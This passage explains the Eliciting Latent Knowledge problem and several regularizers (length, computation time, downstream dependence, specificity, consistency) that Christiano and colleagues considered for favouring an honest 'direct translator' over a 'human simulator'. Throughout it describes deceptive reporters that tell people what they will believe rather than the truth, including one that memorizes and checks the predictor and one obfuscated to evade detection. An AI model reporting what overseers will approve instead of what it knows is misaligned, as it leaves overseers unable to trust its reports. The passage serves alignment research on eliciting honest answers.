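Christiano doubted the comparison from the start. The predictor's model and the correspondence $c$ together already imply most of the human's model of the world, so the bits used to describe $c$ are not simply added to those used to describe the human's model. If a description of $k$ bits has probability $2^{-k}$, the question is whether choosing a correspondence at random is more likely to yield the model that people actually have than choosing a human model directly. He thought that people might learn by looking for simple models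 that predict well, in which case a preference for short descriptions would be close to ideal for finding the human model directly. He saw no reason why a random correspondence would do as well. However, he called the argument shaky and wanted it confirmed in specific examples. In the Game of Life example, the translator can be longer, given the example's assumptions about patterns, but the example does not provide an estimate of the lengths in a trained network.

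### Borrowing the predictor's model of humans

So far we have assumed that the human simulator contains its own copy of the human model. But a good predictor probably models people already, since they appear in its footage and affect what happens. A reporter that can access this part of the predictor doesn't have to store a human model.

Christiano described this shortcut in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*, which predates his post on mismatched world models. He imagines an AI that watches several days of video and answers questions such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. Its model of the world is good enough to include the people who label the training data. To imitate them, the AI only has to find the place in this model that corresponds to what goes into the training set and output what it predicts will appear there. Answering honestly requires it to contain rules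 for expressing its model in natural language, and much of the information in a language can't be compressed.

For illustration, he supposed that the model of the world takes a trillion bits, the honest part that answers questions takes 10,000, and the imitating part takes 1,000. Both versions need the trillion bits, so a penalty on total length favors the imitator by 9,000 bits. The honest part has to specify the meaning of the language again, although the simulated people in the model already know how to use it.

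In the Game of Life comparison, a 1,000-bit simulator would be shorter than a translator for 20 incompressible patterns if each pattern had more than 50 cells, and shorter than a translator for one such pattern if it had more than 1,000. The counterexample would then no longer depend on gigantic objects.

Christiano and colleagues think the reporter will almost inevitably borrow the predictor's model of people if the two are trained together. Their main counterexample nevertheless uses a simulator with its own model of people. Even if the trainers stopped the reporter from borrowing, it could learn to model people by itself, and this could still take fewer bits than honest translation. A remedy that only blocks borrowing would therefore leave the harder problem unsolved. The version without borrowing also needs fewer assumptions, since it applies to predictors in any domain, including those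 that have no reason to model people.

One possible repair is to shorten the translator by having it identify a concept from a few facts people know about that concept, instead of storing the whole pattern. Another is to penalize something other than length, such as computation. Even a reporter that needs only a thousand bits to locate a model of a human being still has to run that model, and a penalty on description length doesn't include the computation this takes.

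## Penalizing computation time

Christiano and colleagues also considered penalizing the reporter for computation time. The simulator has to do inference in the whole human net to answer even one simple question. The direct translator should be able to look the answer up, because the predictor has already inferred what happens and stored the result in its latent state.

In their pseudocode, the program notes the time before the reporter answers and again afterwards, and uses the difference as the penalty. Write $T(r; q, z)$ for the computation that reporter $r$ performs on question $q$ and latent state $z$. On average the penalty is

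$$R(r) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,T(r; q, z)\,\big]$$

Penalizing computation time works only if the reporter's parameters affect how long it runs. Many networks perform the same multiplications on every input, so penalizing their running time would have no effect on what they learn. The reporter needs a design that lets it stop early or skip parts of its computation. The trainers would calculate the time from the network's design and the input instead of using a clock, because gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the parameters. They could also set a fixed limit on computation or, as with the penalty on length, train a reporter for a single question.

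### Large predictors and easy questions

The breaker can start by enlarging the predictor, as in the counterexample to the description-length penalty. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor whose net has $10^{13}$ nodes. The translator might have to look at many of them to answer almost any question, which takes a long time even if it does little with each. If the simulator took the same time regardless of the predictor's size, a large enough predictor would make the translator the slower of the two, and the penalty would select the simulator.

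But the simulator's time depends on how hard it is to reason from the footage to an answer. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the translator reads all $10^{13}$ nodes at one operation each, while the simulator has to consider $k$ yes-or-no facts about what might have happened off camera, such as whether somebody cut a particular wire. If the simulator checks every combination against the footage, also at one operation each, it needs $2^k$ operations.

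| Unknown facts $k$ | Human simulator (operations) | Direct translator (operations) | Faster reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $1.0 \times 10^{6}$ | $10^{13}$ | Simulator |
| 40 | $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ | $10^{13}$ | Simulator |
| 43 | $8.8 \times 10^{12}$ | $10^{13}$ | Simulator |
| 44 | $1.8 \times 10^{13}$ | $10^{13}$ | Translator |
| 50 | $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ | $10^{13}$ | Translator |

The simulator takes about a ninth as long as the translator at $k = 40$ and about 113 times as long at $k = 50$.

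So a harder question can make up for a larger predictor. If the predictor's net grows tenfold, the translator takes ten times as long, but four more unknown facts multiply the simulator's time by sixteen. One of the report's authors gave a reader a similar reason for expecting more from a penalty on time than from one on length. By relying on work the predictor has already done, the translator can save at most the length of the human model, which is fixed. It also saves the time that inference in the human model would have taken, which can grow with the size of the computers.

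The penalty still fails if the training set contains no such questions. If $k$ is never above 40, the simulator never needs more than about $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ operations, and the breaker can choose a predictor that takes more operations than that to read. Christiano and colleagues settled on this counterexample, that inference in the human net may not be very hard in the training cases.

Christiano and colleagues also compare running times in the Game of Life, where the predictor tracks cells and people see only counts of live cells. They assume that it takes little time to look up an object's pattern, extract the counts or query a history of objects. The translator then mostly compares a region with the pattern cell by cell, so its time grows in proportion to the number of cells in the pattern. The simulator mostly checks which histories of objects fit the counts. They also assume that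 if familiar objects are larger, people count over larger blocks, so the simulator's time grows more slowly than the number of cells. For example, if a pattern grows from a million cells to 100 million and the blocks grow by the same factor, the translator makes 100 times as many comparisons, but the number of counts stays the same. The translator is therefore slower than the simulator if the object is large enough. But this assumes that the number of histories stays manageable. If the simulator had to check $2^{50}$ of them, it would be slower than a translator comparing 100 million cells.

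### What counts as time

The comparison also depends on what the trainers measure. A review of proposals to favour fast programs, *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, describes several options. Trainers can count the steps a program takes, either on average or on the slowest input. They can also describe the program as a circuit and count its components, or measure its depth, which is the longest chain of components from an input to an output. Adding eight numbers in pairs takes seven additions, but the circuit's depth is only three because it can do four additions at once, then two, then one.

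Measuring computation time by depth greatly reduces the gap between the reporters. With enough parallel hardware, the translator could combine information from $10^{13}$ nodes in 44 rounds. The simulator could combine the results of $2^{40}$ checks in 40 rounds and those of $2^{50}$ checks in 50. If each check takes negligible time, the penalty favors the same reporter as before, but on the harder question the translator's advantage falls from a factor of 113 to six rounds out of 50. With a smaller relative advantage, fewer label errors can be tolerated.

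A limit on the slowest answer also works differently from a penalty on the average. With a limit of $10^{14}$ operations, the simulator could not finish a question with $k = 50$, but both reporters could finish one with $k = 40$ with time to spare. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* reports Paul Colognese's argument that such spare time leaves a program room to misbehave, whereas a penalty on the average discourages wasted computation on every input.

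A reporter might also compute some conclusions in advance and store them in its parameters. It would then answer quickly, but only because it was enormous. The review favours penalizing the number of components in a circuit, since this also limits how long the circuit's description can be, and a table of $2^{40}$ stored conclusions would incur a large penalty. But it warns that training could still select the simulator unless the trainers adjust the penalty carefully.

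### Finding questions that are hard enough

Finding the most likely explanation for an observation in a Bayes net can be extremely hard, even though it is easy to generate a possible course of events by choosing a value for each variable in turn, given the ones it depends on. Christiano and colleagues give the example of an operator who writes a message and quickly encrypts it. An equally knowledgeable observer who sees only the encrypted text would need exponential time to recover the message. Finding a 128-bit key by trying every possibility would take up to $2^{128}$ attempts, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$.

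Asking what the message said wouldn't separate the reporters, even though the operator could tell the trainers the right answer, because the predictor can't decrypt the text either. During training, the latent state represents the predictor's estimate of what happened, given the footage. If the predictor has not recovered the message, the translator cannot find it there. Both reporters fail to answer the question, and the penalty pushes both to spend little time on it.

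The trainers could instead let the predictor generate an episode from the beginning. It could invent a message, encrypt it and forecast footage of the encrypted text, and its latent state would then contain the message. But since the episode never took place, no operator would know the message. The trainers would have to get the answer from the latent state, and they need a reporter to do that.

A useful question must therefore be hard for the simulator but not for the predictor, and somebody must be able to label it correctly. The camera's software weaknesses might provide such questions. Suppose an operator tampers with the camera by exploiting one of $2^{50}$ possible combinations of weaknesses, and knows which one he used. If the predictor correctly predicts that the footage will look normal, it must have computed what his commands do to the camera. The translator can then use that result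 to report the tampering, while the simulator has to search for an explanation that a person would accept.

It isn't clear that anyone could reliably produce such episodes. An operator can exploit the weakness deliberately only if people understand the software well enough, but then the simulator may be able to follow the commands one by one in the human net, as the predictor does, without searching. The trainers need cases in which a plan is easy to make but hard to reconstruct, even for an observer with the same concepts and the best help the available compute can provide.

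Such cases must also be common enough. Suppose that a proportion $s$ of the training questions have $k = 50$, that the simulator answers the rest in negligible time, and that $\lambda$ is set so that $10^{13}$ operations add 0.01 to the loss. The translator answers every question correctly, using $10^{13}$ operations each time. On the questions with $k = 50$, the simulator can either complete the search, which takes 113 times as many operations, or guess immediately and be wrong half the time.

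| Proportion of hard questions | Direct translator | Simulator that searches | Simulator that guesses | Lowest total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.010 | 0.0056 | 0.0025 | Simulator that guesses |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.0113 | 0.0050 | Simulator that guesses |
| 5% | 0.010 | 0.0563 | 0.0250 | Direct translator |

In this example, the translator scores best only if more than 2% of the questions are hard. The trainers could discourage guessing by reducing $\lambda$, which gives time less weight relative to wrong answers. This lowers the threshold only to about 0.9%. Below that, even a simulator that completes every search takes less time on average than a translator that reads $10^{13}$ nodes for every question.

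### Why the time penalty remains an open case

Even a dataset with plenty of hard questions might not be enough. Christiano and colleagues point out that direct translation would also have to be an efficient way to save time, compared with any other change to the simulator. For example, a reporter could read from the latent state which software weakness the operator used, then simulate a person who checks only that one. By translating this single fact, it would avoid the search and might be faster than the full translator. But if an attack later depended on an obscure property of transistors that people don't understand, the reporter would have no familiar weakness to check and would say that the diamond was safe.

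*getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* discusses a further difficulty, mainly as it applies to AI systems that hide their goals. For a large and varied set of tasks, the fastest program may be one that searches for other programs, and the quickest search may find simple programs before fast ones. A time penalty on reporters could therefore select for short descriptions, which would favor the simulator when the predictor was large enough. The review cautions that many of these arguments lack formal proofs and that nobody knows how well they carry over to neural networks.

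Despite these problems, Christiano and colleagues thought this counterexample left much more hope than the earlier ones. The breaker chooses the predictor and the human model, but the builder can choose the training data. They could not rule out a clever dataset that gave the translator a large enough advantage in computation, so they left the question for further research. Checking whether a reporter's answers to different inputs are consistent might provide another source of hard inference.

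Another reason for hope is that it might not take many good training examples to rule out the bad reporters, so the trainers could use a great deal of computation on each one. One of the report's authors made this point to a reader. A group of people with AI assistants could put far more effort into setting a puzzle than the reporter could put into solving it. This is compatible with the invented figures above, which depend on the proportion of hard questions in the training set and not on their total number.

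The direct translator doesn't have to be the fastest reporter. Christiano and colleagues admit that honesty may seem unlikely to be exactly the best strategy for a reporter. They would be content if the reporter with the lowest loss contained a direct translator and used it alongside other methods, because the trainers might then be able to extract it. They think the hardest part of the problem is finding any question to which direct translation is the answer.

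If they had been forced to use such a penalty at short notice, they would have collected examples that demanded as much computation as possible from a bad reporter but were easy for anyone who knew what really happened. They had no good recipe for producing these examples and would have relied on highly skilled people to invent them. In the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the organisers of the 2022 contest allowed that a simulator of people with AI assistants might be too slow. Showing this would require a new argument for why its task is hard, and a way to make that difficulty matter for the training questions.

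### Charging for the finished video

The time penalty counts only the computation the reporter does after it receives the latent state. The reporter can therefore use the finished forecast without being penalized for the computation that produced it, which may have been enormous. Christiano and colleagues thought that a reporter that uses this forecast should arouse suspicion. The predictor computes the forecast footage last, so the footage is furthest "downstream". The human simulator needs the footage because it reasons from what a person would see, whereas the translator can use values further upstream, such as those that represent the diamond itself.

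They therefore proposed a penalty on depending on downstream values. The reporter chooses which of the predictor's values to read, and the trainers charge it for all the computation that the predictor needs to produce them. If $S$ is the set of values that the reporter reads, $C(S)$ the cost of producing them and $T$ the reporter's own computation, the penalty is

$$R(r) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,C(S) + T(r; q, S)\,\big]$$

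The trainers need both terms. If they penalized only $C(S)$, the reporter could read the predictor's inputs, which take no computation to produce, and repeat all the later computation itself without penalty.

Christiano and colleagues compare penalizing computation time to attaching a question-answering module at every layer of a neural network and preferring modules that branch off at earlier layers. The penalty applies to each question separately, so the reporter can use a later layer for questions that need it, and training reduces the average penalty.

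To see the intended advantage, suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera, steals the diamond and leaves. Much later, the screen rips, and the person watching realises the diamond was stolen. The predictor works through these events in 100 steps. The screen goes up at step 10, the diamond leaves the room at step 50, the screen rips at step 90, and the video is complete at step 100.

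The direct translator can answer "no" to "Is the diamond in the room?" at step 50, as soon as the predictor has computed that the robber takes it. The human simulator's answer depends on whether a person will find out, so it can't answer until the predictor has computed the rest of the video. It then also answers "no". Both answers are right, but the simulator has used twice as many of the predictor's steps.

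This advantage persists as the predictor grows. Suppose each step takes $10^{12}$ operations and the reporters' own work is the same as before, with an easy question at $k = 40$. The translator uses $50 \times 10^{12}$ operations for the predictor's steps and $10^{13}$ for reading the nodes, or $6 \times 10^{13}$ in total. The simulator uses $100 \times 10^{12}$ plus about $1.1 \times 10^{12}$, or roughly $1.01 \times 10^{14}$. The penalty therefore favors the translator on a question where the ordinary time penalty favored the simulator. If a larger predictor makes each step and the translator's reading take ten times as many operations, the penalty still favors the translator, which uses $6 \times 10^{14}$ operations against the simulator's $10^{15}$ or so.

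The example assumes that the predictor works roughly in the order events happen. If the predictor instead reached a conclusion about the footage first and worked out where the diamond was only later, the simulator could have the advantage.

### A reporter that sees only the noise

Christiano and colleagues also found a version that needs no separate charge for the predictor's computation. A predictor that allows for chance generates its latent state one value at a time. It computes each value from the earlier ones and a fresh random number, which might determine, for instance, whether the robber drops his torch. Write $\varepsilon_1, \varepsilon_2, \ldots$ for these random numbers, and recall that $x$ is the earlier footage and $a$ the sequence of actions. The latent values are then

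$$z_1 = f_1(x, a, \varepsilon_1), \qquad z_2 = f_2(x, a, z_1, \varepsilon_2), \qquad z_3 = f_3(x, a, z_1, z_2, \varepsilon_3), \quad \ldots$$

$x$, $a$ and the random numbers determine everything else, so the trainers can withhold the latent state and give the reporter only these inputs and the question. They then apply the ordinary time penalty. The reporter has to compute any value it needs from the middle of the list, along with the earlier values it depends on, and must recompute almost everything if it needs the finished video.

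The random numbers are of little use to the reporter until it has done the computation that turns them into events involving diamonds or cameras. In the example of the ripped screen, the translator would recompute only the predictor's first 50 steps, while the simulator would recompute all 100 and then reason about what a person would conclude from the video.

### When belief is certain before the theft

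This penalty fails because it can be easier to predict what a person will believe than to find out what is true. When each step adds to the loss, a reporter can lower its total loss by reading the predictor's values gradually and stopping once its confidence is high enough. Suppose that each step adds 0.001 to the loss and that the reporter already assigns 99.9% probability to the approved answer. Another 40 steps would add 0.04 but reduce the expected loss from a wrong answer by at most 0.001, so the reporter does better by answering immediately.

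A reporter can also save computation by looking for arguments that make further steps unnecessary. Christiano and colleagues suggest that it might run a faster, less accurate simulation of events, which would sometimes be reliable enough to settle the answer. If the predictor's remaining steps require a lot of computation, even a small chance of avoiding them can justify a long search for such an argument.

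The honest version of this strategy stops when it has an argument that the diamond really will be in the room, while a bad reporter stops when it has an argument that a person will *believe* the diamond is in the room. Because truth and belief agree throughout the training set, the bad reporter gets the same answers right. It never has to run longer than the honest one, and sometimes it can stop sooner. If the trainers penalize only answers that a person confidently rejects, the bad reporter may only need to show that she is very unlikely to become confident that the diamond is gone, rather than that she will be confident it is safe.

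Christiano and colleagues illustrate the failure with a careful robber. Before he tries to take the diamond, he tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond in its place. He is competent enough to leave no clue a person could notice, and he will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once he has tampered with the camera, it is certain that nobody will believe he stole the diamond, even though it is still uncertain whether he will.

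Using the same invented steps as before, suppose he finishes with the camera at step 10 and takes the diamond at step 50, and the video is complete at step 100. The bad reporter stops at step 10 and says the diamond is in the room. The translator continues to step 50 and says it isn't. A human simulator that waits for the finished video stops at step 100 and gives the same wrong answer as the bad reporter, after ten times as many steps.

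Training can produce the bad reporter only if the shortcut saves time on at least some training questions. Suppose an unnoticeable fault in one training episode freezes the camera on a picture of the diamond at step 10, and the vault stops a robber at step 50. The diamond is safe, and a person who sees the footage says so. The bad reporter gets the approved answer 40 steps before the translator.

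| Episode | In training? | Direct translator | Simulator that waits for the video | Reporter that stops early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake screen rips after the theft | Yes | No, step 50 | No, step 100 | No, step 50 |
| Camera freezes, robber fails | Yes | Yes, step 50 | Yes, step 100 | Yes, step 10 |
| Careful robber succeeds | No | No, step 50 | Yes, step 100 | **Yes, step 10** |

The shortcut can reduce average computation time even if episodes like that of the frozen camera are rare. If looking for an argument about belief adds the equivalent of a tenth of a step per question, the shortcut lowers the average if it saves 40 steps in more than one episode out of 400. The other episodes give no reason to abandon the shortcut, because the bad reporter answers correctly there too.

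As with the earlier attempts to improve the data, adding episodes in which an operator tampers with the camera and steals the diamond would catch only a reporter that simulates a careless observer. The trainers could exclude episodes in which the predictor determines what the observer will believe before it determines what is true, but they would first need a way to recognise both in the predictor's computation.

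The same danger could arise without an ingenious robber. The search procedure that chooses the vault's actions could find a plan that disables the camera first, because the bad reporter's answer would then be that the diamond will stay in the room.

Other restrictions on what a reporter can read have much the same problem. The Alignment Research Center found that when a reporter can choose which of the predictor's values to use, it may need fewer of them to work out what a person will believe than to work out the truth. However, the reporter that stops early does some direct translation as well as human simulation. When the fake screen rips, it gets its answer at step 50 by finding out that the robber has the diamond. The penalty may therefore force a bad reporter to learn direct translation without ensuring that the reporter uses it when the owner most needs a truthful answer.

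## Penalizing reporters that work with many predictors

Christiano and colleagues also considered how each reporter would behave with a different predictor. The direct translator is specific to one predictor. To find out whether the diamond is in the room, it might test whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which makes sense only if those variables stand for what the translator takes them to stand for. It relies on similar details for every other concept. In a different predictor, the 187th variable might be the voltage on some wire, and the translator's answers would be gibberish. The human simulator only has to find the footage and the actions, so its answers would stay the same if a programmer rearranged the rest of the predictor.

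This suggests a specificity penalty, which is higher for a reporter that works with more predictors:

$$R(r) = \log_2 M(r)$$

Here $M(r)$ is the number of predictors with which the reporter $r$ works well. Roughly, a reporter works well with a predictor if the reporter's answers look plausible to a person who sees the predictor's forecasts. The trainers would add this penalty to a penalty on description length or computation time.

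Because of the logarithm, the penalty is the length in bits of the predictor's description given the reporter. Suppose there were only 1,024 possible predictors, and the simulator worked with 512 of them and the translator with four. Picking one predictor out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. Somebody who already has the translator, and knows that it works with the predictor, has four candidates left and needs only 2 bits. With the simulator she would need 9. The translator's parameters define the reporter and also reveal a lot about the predictor. Christiano and colleagues hoped that describing the predictor and the translator together might take few more bits than describing the predictor alone, and fewer than describing the predictor and the simulator.

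### Searching for a simpler predictor

Nobody can count the predictors that work with a given reporter, so Christiano and colleagues estimate instead how hard it is to find one. Their algorithm starts from the real predictor, with parameters $\theta_P$, and uses gradient descent to look for the simplest alternative that is still consistent with the reporter. To test an alternative, the program has it generate an episode, the reporter answers a question about that episode from the alternative's latent state, and a person scores the answer against the generated footage. If $C(\theta, r)$ is the average loss on these answers, the search minimizes

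$$\Lambda(\theta) = C(\theta, r) + \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where the squared norm stands in for description length. If the search ends at $\theta_A$, the penalty is

$$R(r) = \Lambda(\theta_P) - \Lambda(\theta_A) + \lVert r\rVert^2$$

The difference between the first two terms is the complexity of the real predictor beyond what consistency with the reporter requires. The last term is the complexity of the reporter.

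Suppose the real predictor has a squared norm of 100 and all the answers are plausible, so that $C$ is zero throughout. With the simulator, the search can reduce the predictor's squared norm to 60. With the translator, the search can reduce it only to 95, because the translator's dictionary would no longer fit most simplified predictors. If the simulator has a squared norm of 10 and the translator 30, the simulator's penalty is $40 + 10 = 50$, while the translator's is only $5 + 30 = 35$ although it is three times as complex.

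As written, the algorithm has a flaw that would remove this advantage. A predictor that predicts with certainty that nothing interesting will ever happen is very simple, and almost any reporter can give plausible answers about its footage, so the search would choose it for both reporters. Christiano and colleagues therefore think the test has to cover conditional probabilities, such as how likely an object is to stay where it is from one minute to the next. This predictor would fail such a test because it gives almost every event far too low a probability.

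A reporter could also lower its penalty by making the search difficult. If gradient descent gets stuck near the real predictor, the difference between the two terms is close to zero, and even a simulator looks specific to that predictor. Running the search alongside the main training, and keeping the alternative predictor from one step to the next, makes the search harder to obstruct and saves computation. Christiano and colleagues expect that a real version would need to measure how much the reporter helps to compress each step of the predictor's training, not just the finished predictor.

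### What the translator can earn back

The idea is easier to judge with the lengths written out. Let $K(P)$, $K(T)$ and $K(H)$ be the lengths in bits of the predictor, the direct translator and the human simulator, and let $S(r)$ be the number of bits that a reporter saves in describing the predictor. The reporter and the predictor together then take

$$K(r) + K(P) - S(r)$$

bits. Since $K(P)$ is the same for both reporters, the translator has the lower total when

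$$K(T) - K(H) < S(T) - S(H)$$

The left side is the translator's extra length. The right side can't be larger than $K(P)$, because no reporter can save more bits than the whole predictor takes. So the penalty can work only if the translator's extra length is less than the predictor's length.

Suppose the simulator has $10^6$ bits and the translator has $10^7$, so the translator is preferred only if it saves more than 9,000,000 bits in describing the predictor. If the predictor has $10^8$ bits and 95% of the translator's bits can be reused to describe it, the translator saves 9,500,000 bits and is preferred. Christiano and colleagues saw significant promise in cases like this, where the predictor is much more complex than the reporter, and they thought such cases were typical. But if $K(P) = 10^4$, the translator can save at most 10,000 bits, which leaves it at least 8,990,000 bits worse than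 the simulator.

A predictor this short can still need a long translator if it reuses the same few parameters many times. A low-level model of physics, for instance, has a vast number of variables but a short description, because every atom obeys the same laws. The Game of Life likewise applies three rules to any number of cells.

### The simulator that memorizes

In Christiano and colleagues' counterexample, a bad reporter cheats by storing a copy of the expected predictor. Before answering a question, it compares a randomly chosen part of the actual predictor with the copy. If they match, it answers as the human simulator would. Otherwise, it answers with nonsense.

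One comparison per question is enough to make this reporter unreliable with any other predictor. If another predictor differs from the copy in 1% of its parts, one comparison per question spoils about 1% of the answers, and five spoil nearly 5%. With a few comparisons, the bad reporter can easily be more sensitive to the predictor's details than the translator, which uses only the details it needs. The bad reporter is as specific as a reporter can be, because it works reliably with only one predictor.

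The comparisons take very little time, so if the trainers combine specificity with a penalty on computation time alone, the bad reporter gets the full benefit of being specific with almost no added penalty. If they penalize length, the stored copy increases the reporter's penalty. The table gives the total number of bits for reporter and predictor together in the two invented cases, ignoring the few bits needed for the comparison and anything the plain simulator might save.

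| Reporter | Predictor of $10^4$ bits | Predictor of $10^8$ bits |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | at least 10,000,000 | **100,500,000** |
| Plain human simulator | **1,010,000** | 101,000,000 |
| Simulator that memorizes | **1,010,000** | 101,000,000 |

Memorizing neither helps nor hurts a reporter, because each stored bit adds one bit to the reporter and removes one from the description of the predictor. This depends on giving specificity and length the same weight, which Christiano and colleagues say the trainers must do. If specificity counted double, any reporter would gain by storing a plain copy of the predictor. Both reporters would then be equally specific, and the simulator would win again because it is shorter. If specificity counted for less than about 95% as much as length, the translator in the right-hand column would lose because its greater specificity would no longer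 make up for its extra length.

### Starting conditions

As in the Game of Life, however, a predictor also needs a probability distribution over starting conditions, which in the real world has to cover the arrangements of atoms that make up people. This part can't be short, because it contains all of the predictor's information about human psychology. This might seem to rescue the penalty by ruling out predictors of 10,000 bits.

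Christiano and colleagues doubt it, because both reporters completely specify how people answer questions, so the simulator saves as much on the human part of the predictor as the translator does. Suppose the laws take 10,000 bits and the starting conditions take another 20,000,000, all of them about people. The predictor is now longer than the translator's extra 9,000,000 bits. But if each reporter saves 5,000,000 bits on the people, these savings cancel, and the translator can still make up the difference only from the 10,000 bits of the laws.

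Christiano and colleagues don't regard the question as completely settled. The starting conditions also cover things other than people. If the predictor has to store the patterns that make up diamonds and cameras, it can reuse the translator's copies of them, which may largely offset the translator's extra length. The breaker would reply with a predictor that stores something simpler, from which people and diamonds develop later. Christiano and colleagues mention this possibility for people, and expect to treat it like other cases in which a model does some learning of its own.

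### Reporters that would be easy to adapt

Without its comparison with the stored copy, the simulator that memorizes would be a plain human simulator, which works with every predictor. Two entrants in the 2022 contest therefore proposed penalizing reporters that would need only a small change to work with many predictors. A translator would incur little penalty, since adapting it to another predictor means writing a new dictionary.

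The Alignment Research Center replied with an obfuscated simulator, in which nobody can find the comparison to delete it. Obfuscating a program makes its workings hard to understand without changing its behaviour. Cryptographers widely consider it plausible that a program can be obfuscated so thoroughly that nobody can do anything useful with it except run it. Adapting a reporter obfuscated this thoroughly to other predictors would be as hard as training a human simulator from scratch. The organisers thought much simpler obfuscation would be enough to defeat the actual proposals.

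Obfuscation makes a program longer and slower, but the breaker can choose a case where the simulator starts out much shorter than the translator. With a predictor of $10^4$ bits, the simulator that memorizes takes 1,010,000 bits and the translator takes $10^7$, so the simulator would still be shorter even if obfuscation made it nine times as long.

The same trick defeats a larger group of entries, which tried to recognise a simulator by what else it could do. A reporter that reasons like a person should contain a model of a person, so some entrants proposed training a second model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's internal values, and penalizing the reporter if this worked. Others proposed measuring how much they had to alter the reporter before it predicted people well, or looking for structural similarities between the reporter and a model known to predict people.

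The trainers need a task that a simulator would do well and a translator badly, so they can't use the training questions. They could ask what people would say when they are unsure of the answer, or how unsure they would claim to be. But an obfuscated simulator can also do badly at these tasks, and its hidden human model is no help for predicting people if extracting it is harder than learning a new one. A low score would therefore not show that the reporter was honest.

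### Christiano's 2021 proposal

Even if these repairs had worked, the translator would still have had a deficit of 8,990,000 bits when the predictor is simple. To close that gap, the builder has to make the translator itself shorter. Christiano and colleagues suggested a way to do this that generalises an earlier proposal by Christiano (2021) for teaching models to answer questions honestly.

That proposal dealt with an imitator that borrows the predictor's model of people. In Christiano's example, the imitating part takes 1,000 bits and the honest part takes 10,000. He proposed describing the meaning of words once and then using that description to shorten the one of the people.

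The model gets both parts, as two separate outputs, and training fills in its parameters in two stages. The first stage covers both outputs and half of the model of the world, but leaves out how people behave. The second stage fills in the rest, on the condition that the two outputs agree on the training questions. Most ways of filling in the people would have them use words wrongly, so the outputs would disagree. If only one way in $2^{10{,}000}$ passes, the condition saves 10,000 bits. Writing $N$ for the length of the model of the world, the total is

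$$\left(\tfrac{N}{2} + 11{,}000\right) + \left(\tfrac{N}{2} - 10{,}000\right) = N + 1{,}000$$

This is exactly what the model would take with the imitating part alone. Christiano expected a tie at best, and wanted to break it with a second set of labels. People would prepare these more carefully, to catch mistakes that an imitator of ordinary labellers would repeat.

Evan Hubinger worked through the idea with Christiano and collected ways to defeat it in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021). Most of them rely on agreement between the outputs being only one of many conditions that save bits. A model could instead require that one half of each training input be predictable from the other half. Very few models of the world meet that condition, so it saves an enormous number of bits, and it probably also determines how people in the model use language. An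 honest model could include the same condition, but requiring the outputs to agree would then rule out hardly anything more, so the honest part would no longer save as many bits as it takes to specify.

Hubinger tried to prevent this by applying the condition to all possible inputs, so that a model couldn't get information about the real training data without using bits to specify it. The outputs would then have to agree even about situations that no person could understand, so the honest model needs an exception for those. The exception opens another loophole, which Hubinger called "rocks for brains". If the second stage fills in people who understand nothing, the exception covers every question and the outputs never have to agree. Such people would not fit the training data, but they make the condition so simple to meet that meeting it saves almost no bits. Hubinger considered this basically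 fatal to the revised version, though he thought the trainers might replace the exception with a list of basic facts that they could specify without a model of people.

The arithmetic also assumes that dividing the parameters between the two stages has no downside, and Hubinger had no satisfactory way to guarantee this. Earlier, in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano wrote that he didn't think he had succeeded, but he was reasonably optimistic that some other approach could handle both label errors and borrowed models of people.

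The proposal does even less against a simulator that has its own copy of the human model. In *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches*, Christiano pointed out that this simulator can shorten its description of the human's model by requiring it to forecast roughly the same observations as the predictor's model in familiar situations. The two should agree there because they describe the same world. The honest model still has to specify the whole correspondence between the two models, and he found it very plausible that the simulator would be shorter.

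### Describing a concept by a few facts

The 2021 proposal uses consistency to fill in part of the predictor, and Christiano and colleagues wanted to use it to fill in part of the reporter as well. Suppose the predictor represents the world in terms of quarks. A person can't say which arrangements of quarks are diamonds, but she knows that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and occur in the earth's mantle. The translator could store a few such facts and a family of possible rules for recognising a diamond, instead of the rule itself. A search would then look through the family for a rule that fits the facts when applied to this particular predictor.

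A few facts may be enough to identify diamonds. Everything else people know about them can then be predicted, and correct predictions confirm that the search found the correct rule. The human simulator can't be shortened this way, because it needs all of that knowledge to reason as a person would. If the families and facts for every concept took 100,000 bits, the translator would shrink from $10^7$ bits to a tenth of the simulator's length. The facts could be part of the reporter, or the reporter could leave gaps for the search to fill in whatever way a human overseer judged consistent.

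This repair should help most where the specificity penalty fails. If a predictor is very simple, there ought to be a short specification of how to translate it, even if the finished translation is long. A reporter that had to work out the translation again for each question would be far too slow, but here the search runs only once, before anyone asks a question. Christiano and colleagues thought that combining the two ideas might make the predictor and translator together simpler than the predictor and simulator together.

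The search may find a human simulator. One such rule is "a diamond is whatever a person watching the footage would take for a diamond". Diamonds are also rare, hard and sparkly and come from the mantle under this rule, because people believe they do. The facts therefore don't rule it out, so the family of rules must exclude it, and nobody knows how to write down a family that contains the honest rule for an arbitrary predictor but not this one. A penalty on the rules in the family would also work, but it would have to distinguish the honest rule from the simulator's, which is the builder's original problem.

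Christiano and colleagues saw one advantage in moving the problem there, which was that the trainers wouldn't have to design the family or the penalty by hand. The reporter could learn them during training, which would favour any choice that made the whole description shorter. They thought this was worth doing if nothing better turned up. But training can find a suitable family only if one exists, and they had no argument that one does.

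## Penalizing inconsistent answers

The penalties on length, time and specificity depend on a reporter's parameters or on how it computes an answer. Christiano and colleagues also looked for a penalty based on the answers themselves. A single answer can't distinguish the two reporters, because the human simulator gives whatever answer a person would approve. But a reporter answers many questions, and its answers may fit together in a way that no real course of events would produce.

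The simplest test is whether the answers about a single episode fit what people know about the world. As with the specificity penalty, the trainers could test conditional probabilities. For example, they could ask the reporter where a block is at each time and penalize the reporter if its answers have the block moving much more than people expect. Someone who knows only that $A$ is more likely when $B$ is true, or that the probability of $A$ given $B$ is between 0.2 and 0.6, could set a looser test. People could also read all the answers about an episode and judge whether they make sense together.

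This test barely penalizes the human simulator, which takes its answers from the human net. The human net contains the same beliefs about blocks, so the simulator's answers also describe blocks as staying where they are.

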